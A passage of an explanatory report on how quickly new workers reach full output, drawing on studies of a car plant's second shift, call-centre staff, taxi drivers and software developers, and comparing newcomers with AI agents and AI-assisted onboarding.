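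Benkard studied a different product over a much longer period, so Thompson's result does not refute his. But even Benkard's estimate implies little loss for a project that runs for a month without interruption. By that estimate, a month's pause would raise labour per unit by only about 1 percent on an 80% curve. Losing people is a separate risk, because someone who resigns takes all their knowledge at once. Measuring how much of a plant's knowledge its workers hold would require replacing the workers while leaving the plant as it is.

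### A second shift at a car plant

A car maker came close to running that experiment. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) uses records from a major car producer's assembly plant. The records covered the hundreds of separate processes along the production line, so they showed where defects occurred as well as how many there were. Older studies typically had one cost figure for a whole plant or ship.

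Defects at the plant fell by roughly 70 percent over the first eight weeks of production and more slowly afterwards, as on other learning curves. Defects measure quality directly, so this improvement cannot come from the kind of trade-off Thompson found at Calship, where ships took less labour but were more likely to crack.

At first the plant ran only one shift. The second shift started several weeks later with different workers, who had prepared by watching the first shift for a week. They used the same production line and procedures, but they had not built the cars that the first shift had learned from.

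The second shift's defect rate began at about the level the first shift had reached by then, so the newcomers did not have to repeat the first shift's learning curve. If the improvement had consisted entirely of what the first shift's workers knew and could do, the second shift should have started at about the defect rate the first shift had on its opening day.

We can express the part of the improvement that newcomers receive as

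inherited share = (D₀ − D₂) / (D₀ − D₁)

Here D₀ is the first shift's defect rate at the start of production, D₁ is the first shift's rate when the second shift begins, and D₂ is the second shift's starting rate. As an invented example, suppose the first shift has gone from 50 defects per car to 10. If the second shift starts at 50, the inherited share is zero, and if it starts at 10, the share is 100 percent. If it starts at 18, the share is 80 percent, and the new workers have to learn the remaining 20 percent themselves. The real second shift's inherited share was close to 100 percent.

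Two other patterns in the records are consistent with this. A process that caused many defects on one shift tended to cause many on the other, even though different people carried it out. Absences also had only a modest effect on defects. If the regular workers had held most of the knowledge, defects should have jumped whenever many of them were absent.

Levitt and colleagues conclude that the plant's workers were important in acquiring the knowledge but did not retain most of it. They consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker might report that a door seal keeps slipping, and an engineer might then change the clip that holds it. After that, nobody on either shift needs to know that the seal used to slip. The improvement depends on someone acting on the report. Older studies, by contrast, made productivity gains seem to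 arise spontaneously when production increased, leaving managers nothing to do, according to a summary of the study by Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches.

The second shift is a good but imperfect test. Its workers could have learned some things directly from the first shift during their week of watching. They could have learned more from supervisors and engineers who had been there since the start, and a plant that lost those people along with the first shift might have done worse. Better parts from suppliers would have helped both shifts equally. The records describe defects on a moving line, which sets much of the pace, so they cannot show whether a newcomer would have been slower at self-paced work.

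It is also only one plant, with a system for collecting and fixing problems. A company that never asked its workers what was going wrong would probably keep less of what they learned.

### What newcomers can use

Knowledge built into equipment is the easiest for a newcomer to use. A redesigned clip holds a seal in place even if the worker has never heard of the problem it fixes. A written procedure is harder to use, because the newcomer has to find it, read it and recognise when it applies. If the knowledge exists only in an experienced worker's judgement, the newcomer has to learn it from that worker or rediscover it, and can only rediscover it after the worker leaves.

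An AI agent with frozen weights that joins the work would likewise benefit at once from an improved tool, and from a procedure if it could open the file and apply it correctly. To use what the staff know but never wrote down, it would have to ask them. A human newcomer starts in the same position but can acquire that knowledge over the following weeks, while the agent would have to keep it in stored notes.

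A plant's learning multiplier is therefore a poor measure of how much worse a worker who never learns would perform. In the invented example where the second shift starts at 18 defects per car, the plant has already cut defects by 80 percent, from 50 to 10. A worker who arrives then and never improves stays at 18, almost twice the experienced shift's rate but far below the original 50. But if no worker had ever learned, the plant might never have found the improvements that reduced defects, unless workers could still spot problems and have them fixed.

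How much a newcomer inherits probably depends on the kind of work. Car assembly workers repeat short, standard operations many times a day, so a fault shows up quickly and one fix helps thousands of cars. Lockheed built only 250 TriStars, and each took a very large number of different operations. If Benkard is right, the drawings and tools that stayed in the factory did not preserve enough knowledge to stop labour per aircraft from rising.

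A project of a few weeks is more like the airliner because it has few repetitions, but some projects consist largely of documents or code, which leave a fuller record than an airframe does. We can't tell from the car plant which of these differences matters more for office work. Output records of new employees are more useful for that, because most people join a workplace that already has its tools and procedures, so their improvement over the following months comes mostly from what they had to learn themselves.

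## How long do new employees take to reach full output?

In jobs where researchers have measured each newcomer's output, most of the improvement comes within the first two to eight months. The share of full output at which newcomers start varies much more. New taxi drivers in New York began at just over 90 percent of experienced drivers' hourly earnings, while new staff at a Dutch call centre began at about 60 percent of the speed they reached after a year.

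Newcomers seem to level off much sooner than whole factories, whose costs can keep falling for years. The economist Andrew Weiss studied newly hired production workers and found large gains in their first few months but no noticeable improvement after six months. He concludes that these workers' own learning did not cause the large gains that come as cumulative output grows. The evidence from the car plant's second shift fits this conclusion.

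### Windshields, phone calls and taxi fares

The estimate that the windshield installers in Shaw and Lazear's study started at 65 percent of full output assumes that their output levelled off after rising 53 percent in eight months. It may have kept rising, because De Grip, Sauermann and Sieben (2016), in *The Role of Peers in Estimating Tenure-Performance Profiles*, report that the same study found a gain of 82 percent after a full year. If so, output rose another 19 percent in the last four months, and the installers would have started at 55 percent of full output.

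De Grip and colleagues' own data cover 284 new staff at a Dutch telephone company's call centre, who answered questions and complaints from mobile phone customers. The company recorded each person's weekly average time to deal with a call and log the result. The researchers converted this average into a speed, so someone who takes half as long per call counts as twice as productive.

Newcomers were 48 percent faster after six months than in their first month, and 64 percent faster after a year. Their first-month speed was therefore 61 percent of their one-year speed. They started below that level, because the first month's average includes some of the quickest learning. Each doubling of time in the job added about the same amount of speed. Extending that pattern back to the first week puts newcomers at roughly half of their one-year speed, even after about three weeks of training before their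 first call.

Counting in months makes this learning look slower than it was, because the newcomers worked only 24 hours a week on average. Their first year came to about 1,090 hours, or 27 full-time weeks. Full-timers improved significantly faster per calendar week than part-timers, as we would expect if learning depends on time spent on calls, but the people who choose full-time work may also differ from those who choose part-time work.

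Faster calls could be worse calls, so De Grip and colleagues also calculated a combined measure that penalises repeat calls. The gain remained large on this measure, although the share of customers who rang back within seven days rose slightly during a newcomer's first three months and then steadied.

Newcomers to the call centre who sat next to experienced colleagues improved faster in their first three months, but over longer periods the difference was not statistically significant. Managers assigned newcomers to whichever teams had vacancies, so chance largely decided who got experienced colleagues. De Grip and colleagues estimate that each newcomer lost the equivalent of 102 working hours to learning in the more experienced teams and 160 in the less experienced ones.

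New York taxi drivers had much less to gain from experience. *Learning by Driving* (Haggag, McManus and Paci, 2017) compares 1,771 new drivers with 4,522 experienced ones, using records of the city's 171 million yellow-cab rides in 2009. Its main measure is the fares a driver collected in the hour after the third drop-off of a shift, when few drivers are about to take a long break or go home.

Brand new drivers earned about 9 percent less than experienced drivers at the same time and place. The average new driver's earnings rose by 7 percent between the first shift and the hundredth, with little improvement after about the fortieth. New drivers worked on about 70 percent of days, so 40 shifts took them roughly eight weeks.

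New drivers started at a high share of full output partly because they already had most of the skill. They could drive, and the city required them to take a course and pass a geography test. They mainly still had to learn where to find the next passenger. A new driver took about 10 percent longer on each search, or 1.4 more minutes.

The earnings gap between new and experienced drivers depended on where the last passenger got out. After a drop-off in the easiest places, new drivers earned almost the same as experienced ones. After one in the hardest places, they earned 14 percent less on their first shift, though they caught up fastest there. Some of what they learned was local, since earlier drop-offs in a neighbourhood improved a driver's earnings there more reliably than drop-offs elsewhere did. A study that measures only easy work may therefore find that newcomers are fully productive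 on their first day.

Navy recruiters are at the other extreme. De Grip and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Carroll and co-authors in which recruiters raised their output by roughly 350 percent in their first year, which gives a starting share of about 22 percent. A recruiter may need weeks of conversations before anyone signs up, so the low output in the first month probably reflects the length of that process as well as a lack of skill.

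### Who stays and who gets the good shifts

Departures can inflate the apparent gain. Suppose six of a company's ten installers always fit five windshields a day and the other four always fit three, for an average of 4.2. If the four slower installers quit, the average rises to 5, a 19 percent increase without any learning.

Following the same people removes this effect, but those who stay may also be the ones who learn fastest. Shaw and Lazear found that windshield installers who stayed longer had higher output and also learned faster early on. The later part of the curve therefore describes an unusually good group, and nobody can observe the output the others would have reached had they stayed. The 53 percent gain probably overstates how much an average new installer would have improved by staying.

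Selective turnover seems to have had little effect on the call centre's learning curve, even though 66 percent of newcomers left the department within a year. The curve for those who left was only slightly below the curve for those who stayed. People who quit within three months improved more slowly, but De Grip and colleagues found no significant difference among those who lasted longer.

Comparing people only with themselves usually makes the effect of tenure smaller, but in this study it made the effect larger. This is probably because the records of people who left early cover only the steep first months of the learning curve, not the flatter part that would have followed.

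A worker's assignments can also change with experience. Taxi fleets often allocate shifts by seniority, so new drivers get the worse ones. Experienced drivers earned an average of $21.37 an hour during the hours of the week when new drivers were most common, and $30.80 during the hours when they were rarest. A driver who moved from the lower-paying hours to the higher-paying ones could therefore earn 44 percent more without improving at the job.

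Haggag and colleagues estimated the gain from experience with and without adjusting for such differences. In their model, earnings after 100 shifts are 100^b times those on the first shift, where b is the learning coefficient.

| Comparison | b | Gain from first to hundredth shift |
|---|---|---|
| New drivers, no adjustment for time or place | 0.045 | 23% |
| Adjusted for date, hour and neighbourhood | 0.021 | 10% |
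| Same adjustment, each driver compared with himself | 0.015 | 7% |

Over two thirds of the apparent improvement disappears, most of it once the model accounts for when and where people were driving.

In other jobs, assignments can hide learning instead. An insurer might give new claims handlers cracked windshield claims and experienced ones house fire claims. The measured learning curve would then be flatter than the actual one, because the work gets harder as the handlers get better. The call-centre curve is easier to interpret because everyone in the department had the same task, regardless of tenure.

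### Why pay is a poor substitute for output

Employers know what they pay each person, but most do not count each person's output. Wage growth would therefore be a convenient measure of learning if pay kept up with productivity. However, the windshield installers' pay rose much more slowly than their output during the first year and a half. After two years, pay rose faster than output, although Shaw and Lazear consider that part of their evidence less reliable.

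At the call centre, workers' speed rose by 64 percent in the first year, while an annual appraisal could raise their pay by up to 8 percent. Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, surveyed a representative sample of firms and also found that productivity grew faster than wages on the job. One explanation is that employers accept a loss on newcomers and recover it later from those who stay. Whatever the reason, estimating ramp-up from wages would understate how much new employees learn and probably make the learning appear to happen later than it does.

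Pay at the call centre was flat and changed only once a year, so learning is a better explanation than extra effort for a steep rise in output in the first few months. If the company had paid a bonus for each call, newcomers might have sped up because they were trying harder.

### A support assistant built on past conversations

If newcomers are slow because they lack experience, they might catch up sooner with access to other people's experience. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) tested this in *Generative AI at Work*, using data on 5,172 customer-support staff at a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant built using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and past support conversations. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore.

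Newcomers with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. The assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced staff. The most experienced and skilled staff gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

*The Economics of Generative AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a chart of the same data. After ten months on the job, staff without the assistant resolved about 2.6 problems an hour, and those with it resolved about 3.2. The assistant therefore did more than speed up staff's progress to a level they would have reached within ten months anyway.

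Brynjolfsson and colleagues used occasional software failures to check whether the newcomers were learning from the assistant's suggestions or only copying them. When the assistant was down, staff still resolved more problems per hour than they had before they first got it. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains, so they had learned at least some of what it suggested.

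The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. Staff already knew how to handle the common ones, and the assistant had too few past conversations about some very rare ones to suggest anything. The best staff followed the suggestions more and more, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that if these staff come up with fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the assistant may be less able to deal with new problems.

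Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, staff with it may have differed from those without it. A trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba avoided this problem by giving support staff access at random. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that staff with the assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received better customer ratings. But they did not get better at resolving the underlying problems, so an assistant can apparently make someone work and write more like an experienced colleague without making them better at fixing a refund or a late delivery.

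### How the output records compare

The table covers the studies that give new employees' starting output as a share of the level it eventually reached, the time it took to level off, or both. The starting shares for the installers and recruiters assume that output had levelled off by the end of the period measured.

| Job | Study | Starting share | Time to plateau | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
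| Windshield installer | Shaw and Lazear | 55–65% | Steepest gains over by about 8 months | Individual output at one company; better workers stayed longer |
| Call-centre worker | De Grip and colleagues | 61% from first-month average, about 50% from first week | No clear plateau within a year | Weekly call times of 284 newcomers |
| Taxi driver | Haggag and colleagues | About 92% | About 40 shifts, or 8 weeks | Hourly fares, adjusted for time and place |
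| Navy recruiter | Carroll and co-authors | 22% | Within the first year | Individual output; very low first month |
| Production worker | Weiss | – | About 6 months | Productivity of new hires |

De Grip and colleagues suggest that these differences depend on how much a job requires people to learn and how much of that they can learn beforehand. An occupation with long vocational training might therefore have a high starting share even if the work is difficult. The Navy recruiters' 22 percent is the least useful figure for other jobs because it may largely reflect the delay before a first recruit signs up.

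In all five jobs, people repeat one kind of task many times, unlike in many projects that last several weeks. Studies of software developers cover work that is closer to such projects.

### What employers say about their new hires

Researchers can also ask employers how productive their new hires were, which works even for jobs without countable output. *The Impact of Previous Training on Productivity and Wages* (Bishop, 1994) analysed a survey from the Employment Opportunity Pilot Projects, conducted by telephone in 1982 at 3,412 randomly selected American workplaces. Owners or supervisors rated the productivity of the last person hired before August 1981 during the first two weeks, during the next eleven weeks and at a later date.

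The first two periods are about as long as many projects, so the survey could help estimate how much people improve during one. But employers gave their ratings from memory, often many months later. Also, 70 percent of the workplaces in Bishop's main comparison had fewer than 50 employees, though the owner of a small firm usually knows how well each person works.

A bigger difficulty is that the ratings may not be proportional to output. Suppose an owner rates a new machinist 50 out of 100 for the first fortnight and 80 a year later. If the ratings are proportional to output, the machinist started at 63 percent of the later output. But the owner may have used the scale like school marks, with 50 meaning poor and 80 meaning good, in which case the 63 percent figure could be wrong.

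Bishop notes that such ratings compare a worker with others at the same firm, so the scores may not be comparable between firms, or even between jobs within one firm. He therefore compared 659 pairs of people, each pair hired by the same employer for the same job. This is a sensible way to study the value of previous training, but the ratings still can't be read as the share of full output at which new employees start.

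The survey is more useful for measuring how much of other people's time a newcomer takes up. A newcomer's own output record doesn't include the work that colleagues put aside to help. Bishop combined formal training, help from supervisors and colleagues, and time spent watching others into one index. In the first three months, the average investment in a new hire was worth 168 hours of a co-worker's time. A few very high figures raised that average, and the geometric mean, which gives them less weight, was 93 hours. John Barron and co-authors analysed the same survey in a 1989 paper and found that watching others made up a substantial part of the investment in learning.

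### Why onboarding figures run from weeks to over a year

Popular articles about onboarding new staff give ramp-up times from a couple of weeks to more than a year. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of full output. Even for the Dutch call centre alone, one could give three different ramp-up times, depending on the definition.

| Finishing line | Ramp-up time |
|---|---|
| 80% of the speed reached after a year | About 3 months |
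| 90% of that speed | About 6 months |
| 100% of that speed | 12 months |

The three-month figure is an estimate from the logarithmic curve, and the other two follow from the measured gains. Someone who waited for all improvement to stop might report an even longer time, because a logarithmic curve never flattens completely.

Another problem with defining full output as the average output of established colleagues is that some employees will never reach it. Bishop cites research on variation in output among people doing the same job, which found a standard deviation of about 14 percent of the average for factory operatives, 28 percent for craft workers and 35 percent for sales clerks. A sales clerk whose long-run output is one standard deviation below average will only reach 65 percent of the average, so this definition would count them as still ramping up however long they stayed.

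Some figures describe employers' opinions of new hires and have little to do with output. CBIA's *Entry-Level Hires Have Less Than Two Weeks to Prove Themselves* (2015), an article from a business association, reports a poll of 319 executives at large companies. The headline comes from the 27 percent who thought employers take less than two weeks to form an initial opinion of whether an entry-level hire will succeed. Forming that opinion takes much less time than teaching someone the job. Fullbridge, an education technology company, commissioned the poll.

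CustomerThink published a finding from Customer Relationship Metrics, which sells services to employers, that customers rate call-centre staff highest after 9 to 11 months in the job. The company, which presented the finding at a meeting for its business customers, also says that performance declines afterwards, but average performance could fall without anyone getting worse if the best staff are promoted off the phones. At the Dutch call centre, De Grip and colleagues linked customers' survey answers to individual staff and found that tenure explained little of the variation in customer satisfaction.

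Companies that sell onboarding or training have a reason to favour figures that make newcomers look slow or at risk of failing, because such figures make their services seem more valuable. The figures may still be accurate. But even an accurate ramp-up time is little help in estimating lost output unless we also know how much a newcomer produces at the start. Suppose two newcomers both improve steadily and reach full output in six months, but one starts at 90 percent of full output and the other at 30 percent. The first averages 95 percent over the six months and the second only 65 percent.

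## How long do software developers take to get up to speed on a project?

Software development is closer to a typical multi-week project than fitting windshields or answering phones is. Developers seldom do exactly the same task twice, and much of what they need to know applies only to the code they are working on. A project's *repository* holds its code and a detailed history of who changed what and when, so researchers can count a newcomer's changes much as others counted windshields.

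In the most detailed study, developers took six to twelve months to reach a steady number of tasks per month. When the researchers weighted tasks by difficulty, output was still rising after three years. Research on developers provides more evidence about how long ramp-up takes than about how productive developers are when they start.

### Counting tasks and weighing them

In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus used the change records of four projects to see how developers' output varied with time on the project. The number of tasks a developer completed per month levelled off after six to seven months in the three small or medium-sized projects, and after about twelve months in the large one.

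When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, the plateau disappeared, and productivity rose throughout the three years they observed. Developers' tasks also became more important to the project over that time.

A hypothetical developer illustrates how both results can be true. The difficulty of each of her tasks is the number of hours an average colleague would need to do it.

| Month on the project | Tasks completed | Average difficulty (hours) | Work completed (hours) |
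|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 36 | 10 | 16 | 160 |

Measured by task count, the developer starts at 50 percent of full output and reaches full output in seven months. Measured by the amount of work completed, she starts at 25 percent at most and is still improving after three years. A manager with a long list of small bugs would care mostly about the task count, but one who needs a difficult redesign would care more about the last column.

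The adjusted measure is also flawed, because managers decide who gets the hard tasks and a developer may be ready for them a year before getting one. The importance of a developer's tasks depends even more on how much colleagues trust the developer. Part of the long rise may also reflect selection, as at the windshield company, if weaker developers left early.

Most of the three-year rise would come too late to affect a project of one or two months. The first months matter much more, and output is still rising then on both measures.

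Developers' own estimates are shorter. One developer interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) felt confident after a month and in full control after two. Interviewees thought that people with little work experience needed at least another month. Most interviewees judged by whether they could do their tasks, and a developer can reach that point while still completing fewer tasks than they will later. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021), citing earlier research, says that onboarding can take more than six months, even for developers who move within the same company.

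### New hires in eight Microsoft product groups

In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (2015), Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues studied new developers in eight of Microsoft's large product groups, including Windows, Office and Bing. The first milestone they looked at was a newcomer's first *check-in*, meaning a change added to the main version of the code. The second was matching the median output of existing employees in the same group, measured separately by check-ins, lines changed and files changed.

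The researchers withheld the time units for confidentiality and reported durations only as percentages of the longest one, so the study doesn't show how many months either milestone took. A summary of their 2017 follow-up gives only a vague estimate, that new hires often take "several weeks" to match existing employees.

The typical newcomer matched colleagues on check-ins after 32 to 45 percent of the longest ramp-up time, depending on the product group. The range was 45 to 81 percent for lines changed and 68 to 100 percent for files changed. Newcomers took roughly twice as long to catch up on files changed as on check-ins. Rastogi and colleagues think this is because changing many files requires a broader understanding of the code.

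Middle-level and senior hires took about 20 percent longer than entry-level hires to make a first check-in, and about 22 percent longer to catch up in the number of files they changed. Senior people may get harder first assignments, which would hide the benefit of their prior skill, but the records contain no measure of difficulty.

The time developers took to make their first check-in also did little to predict how much longer they needed to catch up. The correlation between the two times ranged from −0.52 to +0.13 across groups and measures. Most correlations were weak, and most were negative, so slow starters tended to catch up at least as quickly after their first check-in.

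In *EngThrive*, a more recent paper from Microsoft, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) give early contributions more weight. The company tracks the time to a new developer's first and tenth *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code. They claim that even correcting a typo has lasting benefits, because the newcomer has to set up the software, find the right file and learn how the team reviews changes. They also say that by the tenth pull request they have a better than 50 percent chance of predicting a developer's output patterns over the next two years. But they don't explain what counts as a correct prediction or give their full methods, so this is weaker evidence than the correlations.

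Rastogi and colleagues also surveyed developers who had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months, and 411 of 1,189 replied. Of these, 267 said poor documentation had delayed their first check-in. Other common causes were old code, code that depended on other people's work, and waiting for access permissions. Most groups said they caught up faster if they already knew the programming languages and tools, asked questions and had a mentor. In written comments, newcomers said the most helpful colleagues were those who had recently got up to speed themselves.

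Some of these delays involve no learning. A developer who spends her first week waiting for permission to open the code will produce little that week, however much she knows. Respondents also said catching up took longer after a product release, when there was little code to write. Both delays make newcomers look less able than they are, so a learning multiplier calculated from raw check-ins would be too high.

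### Google's measures and the move to remote work

Check-ins are only an indirect sign of how well someone knows a project, so researchers at Google looked for measures that agreed with developers' own sense of progress (Green, Jaspan and colleagues, 2023, *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5*). According to DX's summary, *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, the researchers asked more than 3,000 new developers how far they had ramped up on 17 key engineering tasks, then compared the answers with records from Google's software tools.

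Two of the three candidate measures, normalised active coding time per line of code and normalised number of lines submitted, were reasonable substitutes for the survey. As developers spent longer at Google, they wrote each line faster, submitted more lines and rated themselves as further along. Both measures were too erratic for judging individuals, so the researchers recommend them only for comparing groups, such as people who went through different training programmes.

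The researchers used the measures to study the move to remote onboarding at the start of the pandemic, and estimated that it added three to six weeks to ramp-up time. Some of that delay may come from other disruptions of the pandemic, but newcomers who work remotely plausibly find it harder to ask for help. Rodeghero, Zimmermann and colleagues surveyed 267 new Microsoft developers for *Please Turn Your Cameras On*, and most had joined remotely and never had a chance to meet their teammates in person.

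Google's newcomers named three main obstacles: learning a new technology, poor or missing documentation, and finding someone with the right expertise. Better records could help with documentation, and perhaps with finding the right person. Lines of code measure only part of what a newcomer has to learn. Houck and colleagues estimate that the average developer spends about 15 percent of the day writing new code, or 25 to 30 percent including testing and debugging.

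### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

Output records rarely show how long a newcomer and an established developer each take to do the same work. METR compared the two on real problems from one of its own repositories, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR chose five recent *issues* (requests to fix or change something in the code) and split one into two tasks. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and had outside contractors attempt some of the same tasks.

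Maintainers then scored the solutions as they would a colleague's pull request. A score of 1 meant they could accept the change as it was, 0.75 meant it had small blemishes, and 0.25 meant it needed minor corrections before they could accept it. Only four of the six tasks have contractor times.

| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time (minutes) |
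|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16.2 | 76 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 1 | 13.8 | 64 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 |
| Total | 35 | 356 | | 10.2 | 321 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the individual times are consistent with this. But there are only four comparisons, and each has flaws. The contractor's solution to issue 8 still needed corrections, so the lowest ratio would have been higher if the contractor had finished. The contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task. The maintainer took about five minutes on three of the issues, so small timing errors would change those ratios a lot. For issue 1, the ratio would be 20 if the maintainer had really taken four minutes and 12 if the maintainer had taken seven.

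The ratios vary widely, but the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes. This would make sense if contractors spent about 80 minutes finding their way around the repository and then worked at nearly the maintainers' speed. The maintainer took 235 minutes on one of the tasks that have no contractor time. With an extra 80 minutes, a contractor would have needed 315 minutes, or only 1.3 times as long.

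A second set of timings fits this explanation. METR paid contractors to solve six issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems used to test AI models. It includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four issues had estimates of under 15 minutes, and contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two had estimates of one to four hours, and contractors finished both within two to three hours. The newcomers were mostly slower than estimated on the quick fixes and about as fast as estimated on the longer ones, but this is again a tiny sample, and the estimates are not measured times.

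A newcomer who lost 80 minutes only once would lose little of a month's work, so the ratio does not show that newcomers start out producing a tenth of a maintainer's output. The delay may well grow on longer tasks, though, if they involve more parts of the code or decisions that depend on the project's history.

The ratio also combines several differences between the two groups. Maintainers knew the project, including where to find the relevant code and what had caused earlier bugs. Some contractors also lacked general knowledge, and asked what DVC (a tool for managing data files) was or needed a reminder of bootstrapping (a statistical method). Those gaps would have slowed them down in any repository that used the same tools and methods. The maintainers may also have been better programmers.

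Motivation could also matter, since maintainers use the code and benefit from a good fix, while contractors work for pay. On its other tasks, METR paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, which would encourage them to hurry but also to give up on jobs that looked unprofitable. The wording of the issues also helped maintainers. Issue 8 contained little more than a note that the bootstrapping did not reweight runs, which is a clear request only to someone who knows the code.

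AI models' success on these issues matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers', which is one reason to read time horizons as comparisons with newcomers. But the models failed in a different way from the contractors. They could use the tools that puzzled the contractors, but had trouble with the wider context of the repository. None of their 30 or so attempts at issue 11 produced an acceptable solution, although the issue required only simple comments in ten files.

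### Brooks's law

Newcomers also slow down the people who teach them. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Frederick Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as *Brooks's law*. Experienced developers have to stop work to explain the code, and they are the people a late project can least spare. A larger team also has more people to keep informed. Five developers form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and seven form 21.

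As an invented example, suppose a team adds one new developer. In her first week, she produces 10 percent of an experienced colleague's output and takes up 60 percent of one colleague's time. Each week after that, her output rises by 10 points and the time she takes up falls by 10 points. All of these figures are percentages of one experienced developer's weekly output.

| Week | Newcomer's output | Output lost to helping her | Net effect | Running total |
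|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | −50 | −50 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | −30 | −80 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | −10 | −90 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | +10 | −80 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | +30 | −50 |
| 6 | 60 | 10 | +50 | 0 |
| 7 | 70 | 0 | +70 | +70 |
| 8 | 80 | 0 | +80 | +150 |

Hiring her loses the team nine tenths of a week's work if the deadline is three weeks away, but gains it a week and a half if the deadline is eight weeks away. Whether Brooks's law holds therefore depends on how much time is left.

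Assuming a 40-hour week, her colleagues spend 84 hours helping her, which is close to Bishop's geometric mean of 93 hours for a new hire's first three months. If the help in the table doubled to 168 hours, Bishop's arithmetic mean, the team would not break even until the ninth week.

The help she needs falls only because she learns. If she stayed at her first-week level and needed the same explanations every week, the team would be four weeks' work behind after eight weeks. Someone measuring only her own output would record a small positive contribution and miss the team's loss.

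There is less evidence on how much productivity software teams lose to mentoring. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a review of research, mentions senior developers who said that mentoring affected their productivity. Mentoring may still be worth the time. *Onboarding in Open Source Software Projects* (2013) found that developers with mentors were roughly three times as active as those without. But this was a preliminary analysis of incomplete data, and developers who get a mentor may be more committed to begin with.

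### Do AI tools shorten ramp-up?

An AI tool that explains unfamiliar code could help newcomers and spare their colleagues some interruptions. DX, which sells software for measuring developer productivity, published *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* in September 2025. It reported how long new developers at six multinational companies took to reach their tenth pull request.

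| Use of AI tools | Days to tenth pull request |
|---|---|
| Daily | 49 |
| Weekly | 73.5 |
| Monthly | 84 |
| None | 91 |

DX compared people who used AI to different degrees and did not assign the tools at random, so AI may not have caused the difference, although the headline implies that it did. Daily users may have been keener or better programmers. They may also have worked in teams with newer code and faster reviews, or in jobs with more coding.

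Even if AI did cause the difference, it may not have shortened anyone's learning. After the onboarding period, daily users continued to ship 1.3 changes a week, compared with 0.65 for non-users. At those rates, ten pull requests would take 54 and 108 days. Newcomers took 49 and 91 days, so by this measure neither group started slowly. The gap between the groups looks more like a lasting difference in the number of pull requests than a difference in ramp-up time. DX does not explain how it calculated these averages, so the small discrepancies may mean nothing.

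Reaching a tenth pull request is also a poor sign that someone has caught up. In a separate DX study of more than 20,000 developers, new hires who used AI daily merged code up to 55 percent more often than experienced colleagues who used it less. The new hires were probably producing more or smaller changes, and are unlikely to have known the code better.

DX has since reported, in Reock's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI*, that the time to a tenth pull request has more than halved since early 2025. A trend across all new hires would be less affected by differences between AI users and non-users, but the mix of companies or the size of a typical pull request may also have changed. A general rise in output explains little of the fall. In DX's *The current impact of AI on engineering velocity*, most organisations had increased their pull requests by only 10 to 15 percent,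 which would shorten the time to a tenth pull request from 91 days to about 80.

Randomised trials are better evidence of cause and effect, although these were not designed to measure ramp-up. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises experiments by Cui and co-authors with 4,867 developers, in which access to an AI assistant raised completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for less experienced developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. It also cites a trial in which experienced maintainers were 19 percent slower with AI in their own repositories, though they believed it had sped them up.

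If AI helps people more when they know less, newcomers should reach their colleagues' level sooner, as they did in the customer-support study, where those with an assistant caught up months earlier. However, the gain for junior developers doesn't measure the gain for newcomers, because a junior developer may have worked on the same code for two years and a senior one may have just joined. Both trials also predate current coding agents, which can search a whole repository and write large changes themselves.

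Such agents make it harder to tell whether a newcomer has learned the project or is submitting changes she could not explain. The customer-support researchers could check whether staff had learned because the AI assistant sometimes failed, and staff kept some of their gains without it. DX's pull-request counts include no similar check, so they don't show what a developer would know about the code without the tool.

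## How much must an experienced person relearn after a move?

An AI agent brings general skill to a new project but knows nothing about that project except what it can read. The closest human comparison is therefore an experienced person who has just changed employer, team or assignment. Such people seem to keep most of their ability, but some of it depends on the colleagues, equipment or subject matter they leave behind. No study directly measures how much of their ability they start with, but a reasonable estimate from the available evidence is 50 to 90 percent.

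A new job usually changes several things at once. If the claims handler joins a rival insurer, she has to learn its computer system (knowledge of a place) and find out who understands flood damage (knowledge of colleagues). She may also have to settle house claims instead of car claims (knowledge of a task). If her output fell, we could not tell which kind of knowledge she was missing, and she might also have moved because her old job was going badly. The most useful studies therefore follow people for whom only some of these things change.

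### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

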